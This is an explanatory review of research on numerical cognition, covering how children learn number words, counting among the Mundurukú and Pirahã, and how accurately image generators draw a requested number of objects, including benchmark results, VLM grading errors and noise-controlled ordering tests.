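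Sarnecka and Carey also tested whether children know that the next word in the counting list means exactly one more item. In one example, the experimenter put four toy frogs in a box, added one or two more, and asked, "Now is it five, or six?" Only the CP-knowers did better than chance, and even they made many mistakes. This knowledge would explain the sudden jump after "three" or "four". A child who has it can work out what "five" and "six" mean from their places in the list, without learning each one separately.

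Performance errors therefore probably don't explain why most subset-knowers fail. These children fail in the same way on tasks that make very different demands, and the few exceptions are mostly children who were close to becoming CP-knowers. It is still possible that children are born with some nonverbal version of the counting principles and need a year to discover that "one, two, three" follows them. But if the principles guide children as they learn the words, as Gelman and Gallistel proposed, it is hard to see why that discovery would take so long.

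Researchers still disagree about where the concept of exact number comes from. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, contrasts Gallistel and Gelman's view that it is a product of evolution with Carey's view that it is a product of human culture. Spelke rejects their shared assumption that counting is central to number.

### Comparing, naming and producing

A child who hands over the wrong number may still be able to perceive number. In *One, two, three, four, nothing more*, Le Corre and Carey (2007) gave 116 children aged three to five the give-N task and two tasks that didn't allow counting. In one, the experimenter put down two cards of circles and asked which had more. In the other, the experimenter showed a card for about a second and asked the child to guess how many circles were on it.

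Two-, three- and four-knowers chose 10 circles over 6, and 10 over 8, more often than chance. On two of every three trials the card with more circles had the smaller total area, so the children weren't just choosing the card with more ink. But when the same children had to name a number, their guesses for 10 circles were on average no higher than their guesses for 6. They could see that one set was larger, but they had not connected larger sets with words later in the counting list.

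Some CP-knowers had the same difficulty. All 71 of them could count out six objects, but 30 of them gave guesses that rose little or not at all as the number of circles went from 6 to 10. These 30 were about as good as the other CP-knowers at choosing the larger set, but they were about five months younger on average. This suggests that children learn to estimate with large number words some time after they learn to count out large sets.

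A wrong answer on one of these tasks is thus weak evidence about how a child will do on the others. A two-knower who hands over the wrong number may compare large sets quite well, and a CP-knower who badly misjudges the size of a set at a glance may be able to count out that many objects correctly.

The 41 CP-knowers who could estimate large sets made the kind of errors expected from the approximate number system. The spread of their guesses, divided by the average guess, was about 0.2 for 6, 8 and 10 circles, but only 0.01 for three circles and 0.12 for four. Le Corre and Carey concluded that children learn "one" to "four" by linking them to mental records of individual objects, not from estimates alone. However, a single system could produce the same errors.

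### Adults without exact number words

Children who don't know what "five" means are also young and inexperienced, so it is hard to tell how much of their error comes from not knowing the word. Some adults speak languages with few or no number words. The Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for numbers beyond five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) found in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* that the Mundurukú could compare and add approximate quantities far larger than that. According to American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?*, they judged sets of dots as precisely as French speakers did.

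Mundurukú speakers had trouble with exact subtraction when the starting number was above four, as in 5 minus 2. Mundurukú has a word for the answer, three, so a missing word for the answer can't fully explain the difficulty. They seem to have estimated the answers, while French speakers calculated them. But the two groups also differ in schooling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of number words.

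The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have even fewer number words. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, described their system as "one-two-many" and asked adults to reproduce sets of up to ten objects. They did poorly above three, and the pattern of their errors suggested they were estimating. Gordon took this as evidence that lacking a counting system limits how people think about number.

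Frank, Gibson and their co-authors (2008) concluded that the Pirahã have no word for any exact number, not even "one". They also repeated Gordon's matching tasks and got a different result on some of them. In one task, as Discover's *Amazonian Tribe Doesn't Have Words for Numbers* describes it, the experimenter put spools of thread on a table and the participant laid down other objects to match them one to one. The Pirahã did this perfectly, even with large sets, but they made mistakes when they had to remember the set, as Gordon had found.

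Someone who can see the spools can get the right number by putting one object next to each, without having a word for that number or any idea of the total. Once the spools are out of sight, the person needs a way to remember how many there were, and an estimate isn't precise enough for a large set. In Science News' *Numbers beyond words*, Michael Frank calls number words "a cognitive technology" for keeping track of an exact quantity over time and carrying it from one situation to another.

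## How well do image generators follow a number, and do their errors look human?

By late 2026 the best image generators nearly always draw the right number of objects when the number is small and the prompt is simple. They mostly fail on prompts researchers picked for their difficulty, many of which involve large numbers.

The usual test for small numbers is GenEval, a set of 553 prompts from 2023 that covers colour, position and other basic skills as well as counting. Its counting prompts specify two, three or four objects of one kind, and an object detector checks the pictures. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that overall GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent generators.

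Even 0.90 is probably too low. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight generators and found that GenEval's automatic judge wrongly fails many recent pictures. Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) scored 82.1% with the automatic judge and 96.7% with people. Those totals cover six categories. If the categories count equally and all the pictures that people failed were for counting prompts, Nano Banana would still get 80% of the counting prompts right. The true figure is probably well above that. In *EPIC* (2026), the vision-language model GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's judge had failed, and passed 190 of them.

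Kamath and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval 2, with numbers up to seven and three to ten requirements in each prompt. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the two kinds of animal and the jumping. The best generator met every requirement on only 35.8% of prompts. That score is weak evidence about counting, because missing any one requirement fails the whole prompt. The best generators met 85.3% of the individual requirements, and a generator that met each one at that rate, independently of the others, would fully satisfy only about 38% of the prompts. Counting was still among the weaker skills, along with spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing".

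Scores on GenEval 2 have since risen. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an automatic score of 33.8 for the generator Qwen-Image and 72.5 for a version retrained to draw from a list, written by a language model, that gives each object its own entry and position. Retraining Qwen-Image on the same pictures with ordinary prose gave a score of 56.2, so the list itself seems to help. The score combines all the skills, so it doesn't isolate the effect on number.

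### Prompts chosen for their difficulty

GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, has 801 prompts. One of the examples its designers started from was a prompt for a photograph of exactly 37 red M&Ms scattered on a wooden table, each clearly separate from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream both got it wrong. One of the nine groups of prompts, "quantity and precision", includes exact angles, ratios and instrument readings as well as large numbers of objects.

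Grading starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice. A picture that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise the grader moves on to the hard questions, about two per prompt. To grade a large count, a vision-language model (VLM) draws a box around each object, checks the boxes one at a time and tries again if some are wrong. An ordinary program then counts the confirmed boxes. If the VLM can't place the boxes after several attempts, the designers leave that task out of the generator's score.

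The strict score is the percentage of graded tasks on which the picture passes every hard question. A prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131 has two hard questions, so a picture with 23 dice and the wrong sum fails. The relaxed score would give it part marks. On quantity and precision, Hu and colleagues report these results:

| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 40.8 | 54.0 |
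| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 11.4 |

Each group has about 90 prompts on average, so only three or four pictures separate Nano Banana Pro from GPT-Image-2.5. The improvement from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5 is larger and more reliable. Chance variation between runs seems small, since GPT-Image-2.5 scored 12.7 when Hu and colleagues ran it again.

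Nano Banana Pro's strict score of 17.1 comes from prompts chosen to be difficult, so it does not measure how often the model gets an ordinary request for a number right. The designers tried each candidate prompt on five generators and kept it only if at most two of them got full marks and the average score was low. They also avoided counting tasks with regular layouts, such as tables and calendars, because they had found that current generators handle them well.

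GPT-Image-2 correctly drew a still life of exactly eight objects when one of their rejected prompts named each object and its position: a red cup to the left of a blue book, a green ball above a yellow box, and so on. That prompt has a separate phrase for every object, whereas with "eight apples" the generator has to produce all eight objects from one word.

A person who wasn't allowed to count would usually fail the M&M prompt too. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.15 who estimated 37 candies at a glance would say exactly 37 about 7% of the time. A model could therefore fail such a prompt and still have a good rough sense of number. An exact-match score also treats 36 candies and 12 candies as the same failure, so it can't distinguish a model that follows the number loosely from one that ignores it.

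### Drawing by writing code

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, got the highest score without using an image generator. Hu and colleagues told it to write a web page that draws the requested picture, and a browser displayed the page. To draw 37 candies, a program can repeat the instructions for one candy 37 times. This loop works like a counting routine, taking one step per item and stopping at the requested number. The picture then shows the number set in the code, unless some candies overlap or fall outside the frame.

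Astra still failed most of the prompts. Repeating an instruction does not help with reading a ruler or drawing an exact angle, and a strict pass requires a correct result on every hard question.

Hu and colleagues attribute the coding models' advantage to their reasoning, but the results with rewritten prompts suggest that reasoning is only part of it. In the "latent computation" group, the prompt leaves out a result that the system has to work out before drawing. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 6.5 there on its own. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the results and rewrote the prompts, the image generator scored 55.8, slightly above the 53.3 that GPT-5.6 Sol got by drawing with code. On quantity and precision, rewriting raised GPT-Image-2.5's score only from 13.2 to 24.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.6 with code. The remaining gap between them is only six or seven pictures, but it is what one would expect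 if the generator had trouble producing an amount even when the prompt described it clearly.

GPT-4.1 rated the drawings made by code as less attractive. On a scale from 0 to 10, Astra's pictures averaged 4.61 and GPT-Image-2.5's averaged 5.51.

### Giving generators the psychologists' tests

Benchmark scores like these don't show whether a generator makes the same kinds of errors as people. In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) looked for human-like errors with two tasks from research on people. In the naming task, a model gave the number of items in a picture. In the production task, a generator drew a requested number of items. Both tasks used from 1 to 10 apples, people, butterflies or dots. The naming task also used cards of neatly arranged clip art, like those researchers show to children.

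To test naming, the researchers prepared 50 pictures for each combination of number and object type, most of them with items scattered at random on a white background. To test production, they asked the generators for 50 pictures of each combination and counted the items by hand. They discarded pictures with malformed objects or an unclear number, which may have made the generators look somewhat better than they were. The last column of the table gives the knower level of a child with similar answers.

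| Model | Task | Correct | Knower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | Naming | 28.0% | At most "one" |
| BLIP-2 | Naming | 29.6% | At most "one" |
| Gemini | Naming | 70.6% | "Six" |
| GPT-4V | Naming | 73.9% | "Six" |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Production | 33.3% | "Two" |
| DALL-E 2 | Production | 38.7% | "Three" |
| DALL-E 3 | Production | 47.7% | "Four" |

No child is a "six"-knower, because the level after "four" is full counting. The labels are therefore a convenient summary of the models' accuracy, but they don't show that the models were at a stage of child development.

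Some of the mistakes involved very small numbers. ViLT and BLIP-2, two older models that answer questions about pictures, sometimes miscounted one or two objects. DALL-E 3 made a few errors even when asked for four or fewer. DALL-E 2 was perfect when asked for one, two or three apples, but with butterflies it was perfect only when asked for one.

DALL-E 2 also made a mistake that nobody would expect from a person who understands basic numbers. When asked for eight dots, it sometimes drew the wrong number of dots, arranged in the shape of the digit 8. The number had clearly influenced the picture, but as a symbol rather than a quantity.

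In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, GeckoNum, in the same year. They gave 1,386 prompts to 12 generators and had people count the objects without seeing the prompts. DALL-E 3 was again the best at producing exact numbers, with 45.2% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the simplest prompts, such as "7 kangaroos", DALL-E 3's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, by 9 from two to three and by 23 from three to four. It therefore got at most half of the requests for four objects right.

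All 12 generators tended to draw too many objects. The idea behind NumBench is that objects go missing because they compete for space. Such crowding may explain some errors, but it can only make the number too small, so something else must be adding objects.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Ten of the 12 generators did better when the number was written as a word ("three") than as a digit ("3"). Most did worse when the prompt also specified a spatial relation, as in "three cats above one manatee".

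Kajić and colleagues also tried vaguer requests. Most of the generators did better with "more tables than pencils" than with "as many tables as pencils". A person relying on estimates would show the same pattern, because many pairs of numbers satisfy the first request, while the second requires an exact match. All of the generators did worst with "no", and even DALL-E 3 kept failing to draw a cake with no candles.

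Rane and colleagues tested three sizes of Parti, a Google generator that builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence, instead of removing noise. They combined the numbers 1 to 15 with 40 names of foods and animals that children learn early. The largest version was fairly reliable up to four, better than the smallest at five and six, and poor from seven onward. It showed no sign of the jump that children make once they understand how counting works.

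As Parti grew from 350 million to 3 billion parameters (its adjustable internal values), the correlation between the number requested and the number drawn rose from 0.41 to 0.66. At 20 billion parameters, the correlation was only 0.68.

All three sizes of Parti did unexpectedly well at drawing nine objects. Rane and colleagues noticed that the model often arranged them in a three-by-three grid, which may be common in its training pictures. Relying on this familiar pattern would resemble the way people recognise the six on a die, and would make nine easy without making eight or ten any easier.

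### Which human patterns appear?

Of the human patterns, the one with the best support in these older generators is that the spread of answers grows with the number. Testolin and colleagues tested for it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the spread and the average:

log(spread) = α + β × log(average)

If the spread grows in proportion to the number, as it does when people estimate, the slope β is 1. If it grows with the square root of the number, as it does when a counter makes occasional independent mistakes, β is 0.5. DALL-E 3's slopes were 0.98 for apples, 1.10 for people, 0.85 for butterflies and 0.98 for dots.

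The other two generators were less consistent. Stable Diffusion's slopes were close to 1 for apples and butterflies but 0.70 for people and 0.60 for dots, nearer to the square-root pattern. Objects appearing or disappearing independently at random would produce a similar slope, so these lower slopes don't show that it was counting. DALL-E 2's slopes ranged from 0.82 for dots to 1.53 for apples.

Each line is fitted to at most ten points, one for each number, so failing to find that its slope differs from 1 is weak evidence for proportional growth. DALL-E 3's four similar slopes are more convincing than any single one, but they don't show how the model arrived at its answers. Testolin and colleagues point out that outsiders can't inspect such a system and don't know what processing OpenAI applies to a prompt before generating the image.

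There is less evidence that image generators, like humans, have a small range of numbers they get exactly right. DALL-E 3's accuracy already fell between one and two, and at four it was below the 60% that the w × n model predicts for an estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15. The largest Parti model came closer. It was "fairly reliable up to four", but its accuracy then declined gradually instead of dropping sharply.

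Newer generators have largely overcome the weakness at small numbers. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) requested between two and six items, such as chairs or the drawers of a dresser, and had people check the pictures. Qwen-Image-2512 passed 92% of the time. Generators fail on GenOlympiad's prompts, but those prompts change much more than the number, so the contrast doesn't establish a human-like limit near four. Finding such a limit would require many pictures for each number, with the same objects and wording throughout.

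Image generators differ most clearly from human adults in how much the type of object affects their accuracy. Nine of the 12 generators in GeckoNum did better with common nouns than with rare ones. In Rane and colleagues' study, unusual adjectives also interfered with number. The largest Parti model's correlation between requested and drawn numbers fell from 0.65 to 0.47 when prompts like "six red apples" became prompts like "six spotted apples", although the requested number stayed the same.

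Very young children can be inconsistent in a similar way. Rane and colleagues cite a 26-month-old who gave one treat to each of his dogs but did not give one pea to each of his toy trains. Adults' estimates of the size of a set depend much less on what the items are.

Of the generators that Testolin and colleagues tested, DALL-E 3 was the most consistent across object types. For each type, they tabulated how often each requested number led to each drawn number, then compared each generator's tables. The lowest correlation between any two tables was 0.93 for DALL-E 3, 0.81 for Stable Diffusion and 0.76 for DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 was also one of only three generators in GeckoNum for which rare nouns made no significant difference.

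Object type still matters for some recent generators. In Li and colleagues' study, FLUX.2-dev produced a picture whose objects people could reliably count for 99.8% of prompts about chairs but only 15.6% of those about traffic lights. Many of the traffic-light pictures showed several sets of lights on one pole. The model's difficulty there is in drawing separate objects that a viewer can count, which it must do before it can draw the right number of them.

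### Who checks the count?

In the studies by Testolin, Kajić and Rane and their colleagues, people counted the objects. Most benchmarks now rely on a detector or a VLM instead. GenEval's automated scoring ranked the wrong generator first. On the original prompts, it gave Qwen-Image 81.4%, Bagel 78.8% and Nano Banana 75.4%, whereas human raters gave Nano Banana 93.1%, Qwen-Image 92.4% and Bagel 87.7%.

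Li and colleagues measured this problem in November 2026, using 6,240 human-checked pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. The prompts requested two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights, or a single object with a stated number of parts, such as a clover with three or four leaflets. They then had several VLMs judge 2,280 of the pictures under different instructions, in 20 combinations of VLM and instructions.

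People passed Qwen-Image-2512's pictures about 25 percentage points more often than FLUX.2-dev's. All 20 combinations shrank this lead, by 7.5 to 25 points, and the worst nearly erased it. Li and colleagues also added a third generator, Z-Image, and judged its pictures with one VLM under four sets of instructions. People passed 71.3% of Z-Image's pictures and 66.6% of FLUX.2-dev's, but the VLM put FLUX.2-dev ahead under all four.

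Traffic lights cause much of the confusion. If a picture shows two poles with several signals on each, a VLM may report the requested number even though people reject the picture. FLUX.2-dev drew many pictures like this, so lenient judges inflated its score. Without the traffic lights, Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev swap places in both the human and VLM rankings, so the reversal depends partly on which objects the researchers chose.

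Two human checkers also disagreed more often about traffic lights than about other objects, reaching the same pass-or-fail verdict on 86% of the traffic-light pictures and 95% of a broader sample. When both considered a picture from the broader sample countable, their counts matched 98% of the time. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as one item rather than in counting the items.

An automatic judge can give a generator roughly the right score while making many mistakes on individual pictures. One detector's pass rate for phones, chairs and traffic lights combined was within five percentage points of the human pass rate, but its decisions on individual pictures matched people's barely more often than chance. It failed too many pictures of phones and chairs and passed far too many of traffic lights, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

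Using a stronger VLM did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 600 clover and traffic-light pictures. GPT-5.5 gave the right number of leaflets for only 60% of the clovers that people could count, and it overcounted by about half a leaflet on average. Claude Opus 4.7 was right for 57%. The prompts had requested only three or four leaflets, a number that people can usually recognize at a glance.

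With traffic lights, GPT-5.5 counted 94% of the countable pictures correctly, but it passed many pictures that people had rejected, so its pass rate was 10.6 points higher than theirs. Claude Opus 4.7 counted only 74% correctly, and its overall pass rate was 5 points lower than people's. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic may do better, but a benchmark score from 2025 or early 2026 probably came from a judge no stronger than these two.

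GenOlympiad's method of checking one box at a time reduces these errors. On 117 hard questions, the VLM's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% when it used boxes or other guide lines. Over a wider set of 365 questions, the automatic grader failed 13 of the 187 answers that people passed and passed 4 of the 178 that people failed. If it made mistakes at the same rates on whole tasks, correcting for them would lower Nano Banana Pro's strict score on quantity and precision only from about 17% to about 16%.

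Leaving out tasks that the VLM can't grade may distort the comparison more. Generators with lower scores also had more tasks left out, often because the objects were too small or overlapped too much to box. Their scores may therefore be too high, since they come from the pictures whose objects were easiest to tell apart.

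## When the picture has the wrong number, did the requested number do anything?

Suppose a user asks for twenty cream pitchers and gets thirteen. The generator may have treated "twenty" as a rough amount, in which case it would probably have drawn more for "thirty". Or it may have ignored the number, in which case it would have drawn about thirteen whatever the user asked for. In November 2026, Yue and Vance published a test that can distinguish these cases, which an exact-match score can't do. They ran it on five generators with public weights, and people counted the objects in 3,088 of the pictures without seeing the prompts.

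Giving partial credit for near misses does not solve the problem. On requests for between 12 and 30 objects, a model that always drew 16 would miss by 27% of the requested number on average, while one that loosely followed the requested number could miss by 38%. A score based on the size of the error would then favour the model that ignores the requested number.

### Changing only the number

The test depends on being able to reuse the starting noise. Yue and Vance generated "a photo of twelve cribs" and then, from the same noise, "a photo of twenty-five cribs". If the number has its intended effect, the second picture should contain more cribs. Over many such pairs, they calculated

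order = pairs in which the larger request gives more objects ÷ pairs in which the two counts differ

An order of 1 means that requesting more objects never produces fewer. At 0.5, the number produced doesn't consistently rise or fall as the requested number increases, and below 0.5 it tends to fall.

For example, they compared the pictures that one model, SD3.5-M, produced for twelve and for sixteen objects, using 16 types of object. The larger request gave more objects for 7 types, fewer for 5 and the same number for 4. Ties are left out, so the order is 7/12, or 0.58. For Qwen-Image the figures were 6, 1 and 9, which gives 6/7, or 0.86, but that result rests on only seven types. The full test is more reliable because it pools all six pairs of requests from twelve, sixteen, twenty and twenty-five, which makes 96 comparisons over the 16 types.

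Comparing pictures of the same object from the same noise also removes a large source of irrelevant variation, the type of object. A generator might draw a few big sofas and many small clips whatever number is requested. In SD3.5-M, object type accounts for about 66% of the variation in the number of objects in large crowds.

### What would a loose estimator score?

An order of 0.7 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Yue and Vance therefore simulated a model that follows the number loosely:

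count = request × e^(s × z), rounded to a whole number

The variable z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and s sets how widely the estimates spread. The simulations used s values of 0.30 and 0.45. For a request of twenty, about two-thirds of the counts fall between 15 and 27 when s is 0.30, and between 13 and 31 when it is 0.45. For values this small, s is close to the Weber fraction, so the simulated estimator is two to three times less precise than an adult with a Weber fraction of 0.15.

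If one ignores rounding, the chance that a request for c′ objects gives more than a smaller request for c is

Φ(ln(c′/c) / (s√2))

With s at 0.45, this is 88% for twelve against twenty-five but only 64% for twenty against twenty-five. Averaging over the six pairs gives an order of about 0.73, or 0.81 with s at 0.30. Yue and Vance added simulated counting errors like those of their own counters, which lowered the loose estimator's order slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.80. The same estimator draws exactly the requested number in only 5% to 7% of pictures when the request is between 12 and 30.

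They then worked out how much scatter, s, the estimator would need to match each model's order, and called that value the model's effective scatter. A model's reach is the range of numbers it still follows. Past ten, this is the range over which its effective scatter is at most 0.45.

### How far do five models follow the number?

Stability AI made SD3.5-M (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) and the older SDXL, Black Forest Labs made FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2 klein, and the Qwen Team made Qwen-Image. The results below come from people's counts of the same 16 object types for every model.

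| Model | Order, 2 to 8 | Order, 12 to 25 (95% interval) | Median drawn for 12, 25 and 30 | Exact, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 (0.65–0.90) | 12, 16, 15 | 21% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.89 | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) | 12, 20, 9 | 13% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 (0.53–0.78) | 14, 18, 18 | 3% |
| SD3.5-M | 0.80 | 0.57 (0.43–0.69) | 6.5, 8.5, 4.5 | 4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 (0.30–0.64) | 4, 2, 1.5 | 0% |
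| Loose estimator | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | | 5–7% |

When the requested numbers are small, all five models draw more objects for larger requests, though not necessarily the exact number. SD3.5-M drew the right number in 94% of its pictures for two objects, 38% for four and none for six. Past ten, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein still draw more objects for larger requests about as consistently as the loose estimator does, while SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev show no clear trend. SD3.5-M and the loose estimator have nearly the same exact-match rate, so that rate alone would not distinguish them.

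Each model's reach is uncertain because only 16 object types were tested. Between 12 and 25, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein have effective scatters of 0.33 and 0.42, just inside the limit of 0.45, but their intervals extend to 0.68 and 0.89. The difference between these two models and the bottom two is better established, because it also appears when Yue and Vance compare the models object by object. SDXL is too close to both groups to assign to either.

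Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein are also the only two of the five models that use a language model as their text encoder. That may help, but they differ from the others in many other ways, and SD3.5-M's text encoders also encode the order of large numbers.

Several models had difficulty with requests for thirty objects. FLUX.2 klein's median fell from 20 objects for "twenty-five" to 9 for "thirty", and FLUX.1-dev's order was only 0.17 on pairs that included thirty. In a small side test of FLUX.2 klein, two of three detectors found fewer objects for "thirty" than for the numbers on either side. The word itself may therefore have caused part of that model's drop, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

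The range over which larger requests produce more objects also depends on what the model is drawing. When Yue and Vance chose objects that a detector could easily pick out, SDXL's ordering score between 12 and 25 rose from 0.65 to 0.78, and the number of objects it drew kept increasing with requests up to thirty.

All of these prompts had the form "a photo of twelve cribs", so the results may not carry over to other wordings or to scenes with several kinds of object. Qwen-Image ran in a compressed version, and SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev ran below their usual picture size. Yue and Vance didn't test closed generators such as GPT-Image-2.5, which would require control of the starting noise.

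### Almost any change alters a large crowd

If the requested number influences the picture, changing it should affect the count more than changes that leave the number the same. Yue and Vance tried four such changes on SD3.5-M: using entirely new starting noise, writing the number in digits, replacing "a photo of" with "a photograph of", and replacing only the noise's fine detail.

To make the last change, they treated the noise as a sum of broad and fine waves. They kept the waves that repeat up to eight times across the picture and took the finer ones from a different noise pattern. This replaces about 98% of the noise, measured by variance, but keeps its broad structure.

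The table gives the average size of the change in log(1 + count), in either direction. A change of 0.5 means going from 10 objects to about 17 or about 6. "Layout kept" is the correlation between tiny greyscale versions of the two pictures, so it measures whether the large light and dark areas stay where they were. The counts come from SAM 3, an object detector, and cover 64 object types.

| What changed | Layout kept, large requests | Change in count, requests of 2, 4 and 8 | Change in count, requests of 12, 20 and 30 |
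|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| All the noise | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Word to digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photo" to "photograph" | – | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Fine noise only | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

For small requests, changing the requested number changes the count more than twice as much as anything else does, usually in the right direction. For large requests, it changes the count about as much as writing the same number in digits does. Across nine requests from 12 to 30 and two starting noises, SD3.5-M's order was 0.50, with a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.54. The requested number accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in the count.

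The number word may still have effects that depend on the object. For example, a particular number might tend to produce more desks but fewer coils. When Yue and Vance made the same change of number from two different starting noises, the changes in count had a weak positive correlation of 0.16. The detector's errors on particular objects could produce some of this correlation, and the effects had no common direction.

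*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in models trained further on synthetic pictures, each starting noise favoured certain counts whatever the prompt said. In SD3.5-M as released, the broad part of the noise fixes the layout but not the number of objects in a large crowd. Replacing the fine noise preserved the layout as well as changing the requested number did, but it changed the count about two-thirds as much. Counts made by people gave a similar ratio, 0.69, though with an interval from 0.38 to 1.20.

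The count also settles later than the layout. By the third of SD3.5-M's 40 steps, the coarse layout of a typical picture already closely matched the finished one. By the tenth, the detector's count was within one object or 10% of its final value in 47% of pictures when four objects were requested and 28% when twenty-five were. Early pictures are blurry, so the detector may at first miss objects that are already fixed.

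### Where does the large number get lost?

A large number in the prompt could be lost in the text encoders, arrive too late to matter, or have too weak a signal to affect the image. Yue and Vance checked each possibility in SD3.5-M.

They first trained a linear probe to estimate the requested number from the prompt's encoding, leaving out one number word each time and testing the probe on it. The probe ordered the held-out word correctly in 89% of comparisons with other numbers for the same object when the numbers were large, and in 98% when they were small. SD3.5-M's encoders therefore represent "twelve" as smaller than "twenty-five", not only as a different word.

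To find out when the requested number affects the image, they replaced it with a different number for five of the 40 steps. With two and four objects, a swap in the first five steps changed the count for 58% of object types, and 76% of those changes were toward the new number. Swaps after the tenth step had little effect. With twelve and twenty-five objects, a swap in the first five steps changed the count for 64% of types, but only 46% of those changes were toward the new number. Writing the original number in digits for the same five steps changed the count almost as often.

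In FLUX.2 klein, which does follow large numbers, the first six of 50 steps were enough for "twelve" or "twenty-five" to change the count, and 82% of the changes were in the right direction according to SAM 3. Two other detectors disagreed about the direction, probably because they miss many of this model's small objects. People do count more objects in its ordinary pictures when the requested number is twenty-five than when it is twelve.

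Amplifying the requested number's effect on the prediction didn't help SD3.5-M either. At each of the first ten steps, the researchers calculated the difference between the denoiser's predictions for requests of twelve and twenty-five, and added a multiple of it. Even with the difference at ten times its normal size, the order for this pair was 0.41, while two and four remained well ordered at 0.88.

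They also tested whether SD3.5-M has a general direction for "more" by adding eight times the difference between "four" and "two" to a request for twelve objects. The median fell from 8 objects to 4. The difference seems to pull the picture toward about four objects, so it raises the count when the picture would have had two and lowers it when the picture would have had eight.

SD3.5-M's denoiser connects large number words with pictures to some extent. Yue and Vance added noise to pictures with known counts and tested whether the denoiser predicted the noise better with the right number in the prompt. At the noise levels of the early steps, the score for distinguishing pictures of twelve from pictures of twenty-five was between 0.68 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two against four, it was 0.90 to 0.99. Most of the larger groups of objects were arranged in grids, so the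 denoiser may have been responding to the grid layout as well as the number.

Adding "seen from far away" to the prompt roughly halved the area of each object, but the number of objects still didn't increase with the number requested, so lack of space doesn't explain the failure. Adding "tiny" raised the order from 0.46 to 0.65 when measured with SAM 3, but there was no clear improvement when measured with another detector.

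Yue and Vance trained SD3.5-M further on 1,653 of its own pictures of 12 to 30 objects, along with 384 pictures of two to four, all with counts that SAM 3 had confirmed. They trained a second copy on the same pictures but shuffled the number words among the pictures of 12 to 30. By human count, the first copy drew a median of 12 objects for every request from 12 to 25, and 12 was also the most common count among its training pictures of 12 to 30. The second copy drew about 35 objects for each of those requests.

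SD3.5-M can therefore draw large crowds, but this training didn't teach it which number word goes with which size of crowd. The training lasted only 1,500 steps, so other training might still work. Rewards for small numbers don't seem to be enough, though. A version that other researchers had trained with rewards for drawing two to four objects correctly reached an order of 0.95 on small requests but only 0.38 on large ones.

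On this evidence, SD3.5-M's trouble with large numbers is mostly a readout failure. A probe can recover the order of the numbers from the text encoding, and this information reaches the denoiser in time, but the number of objects drawn doesn't depend on it in any consistent way. Order alone doesn't specify an exact quantity, so even a model that used this information perfectly might only estimate.

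### Showing the number instead of telling it

Yue and Vance then gave SD3.5-M the number in another form. They took one of its own pictures of two to four objects, such as cream pitchers, cut out a single pitcher and copied it into a grid of the requested size. They mixed the grid with noise in these proportions:

starting state = 0.091 × grid picture + 0.909 × noise

The unchanged model then ran its last 31 steps with the ordinary prompt.

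People found exactly the requested number of objects in 59% of the pictures made with the grid method (95% interval 40% to 76%), compared with 4% of those made from the prompt alone. Each percentage comes from 80 pictures covering 16 object types and five requested numbers between 12 and 30. In FLUX.2 klein, the same grids raised the share of correct pictures from 13% to 93%.

Describing the grid in words helped very little. When the prompt asked for "twelve Xs arranged in three rows of four", with the object's name in place of X, SAM 3 found the right number in 7% of pictures. A noisy grid of plain ellipses in roughly the right colour raised this to 24%, a grid of some other object to 35%, and a grid of the requested object to 52%.

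The models also usually kept the number of objects in the grid when the prompt asked for a different number, such as twelve with a grid of twenty. Across SD3.5-M, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, pictures matched the prompt's number in at most 3.5% of such cases. Changing the object word had a much larger effect. When the prompt asked for twenty of a different object with a similar shape, SD3.5-M repainted most of the grid as the new object in 75% of pictures.

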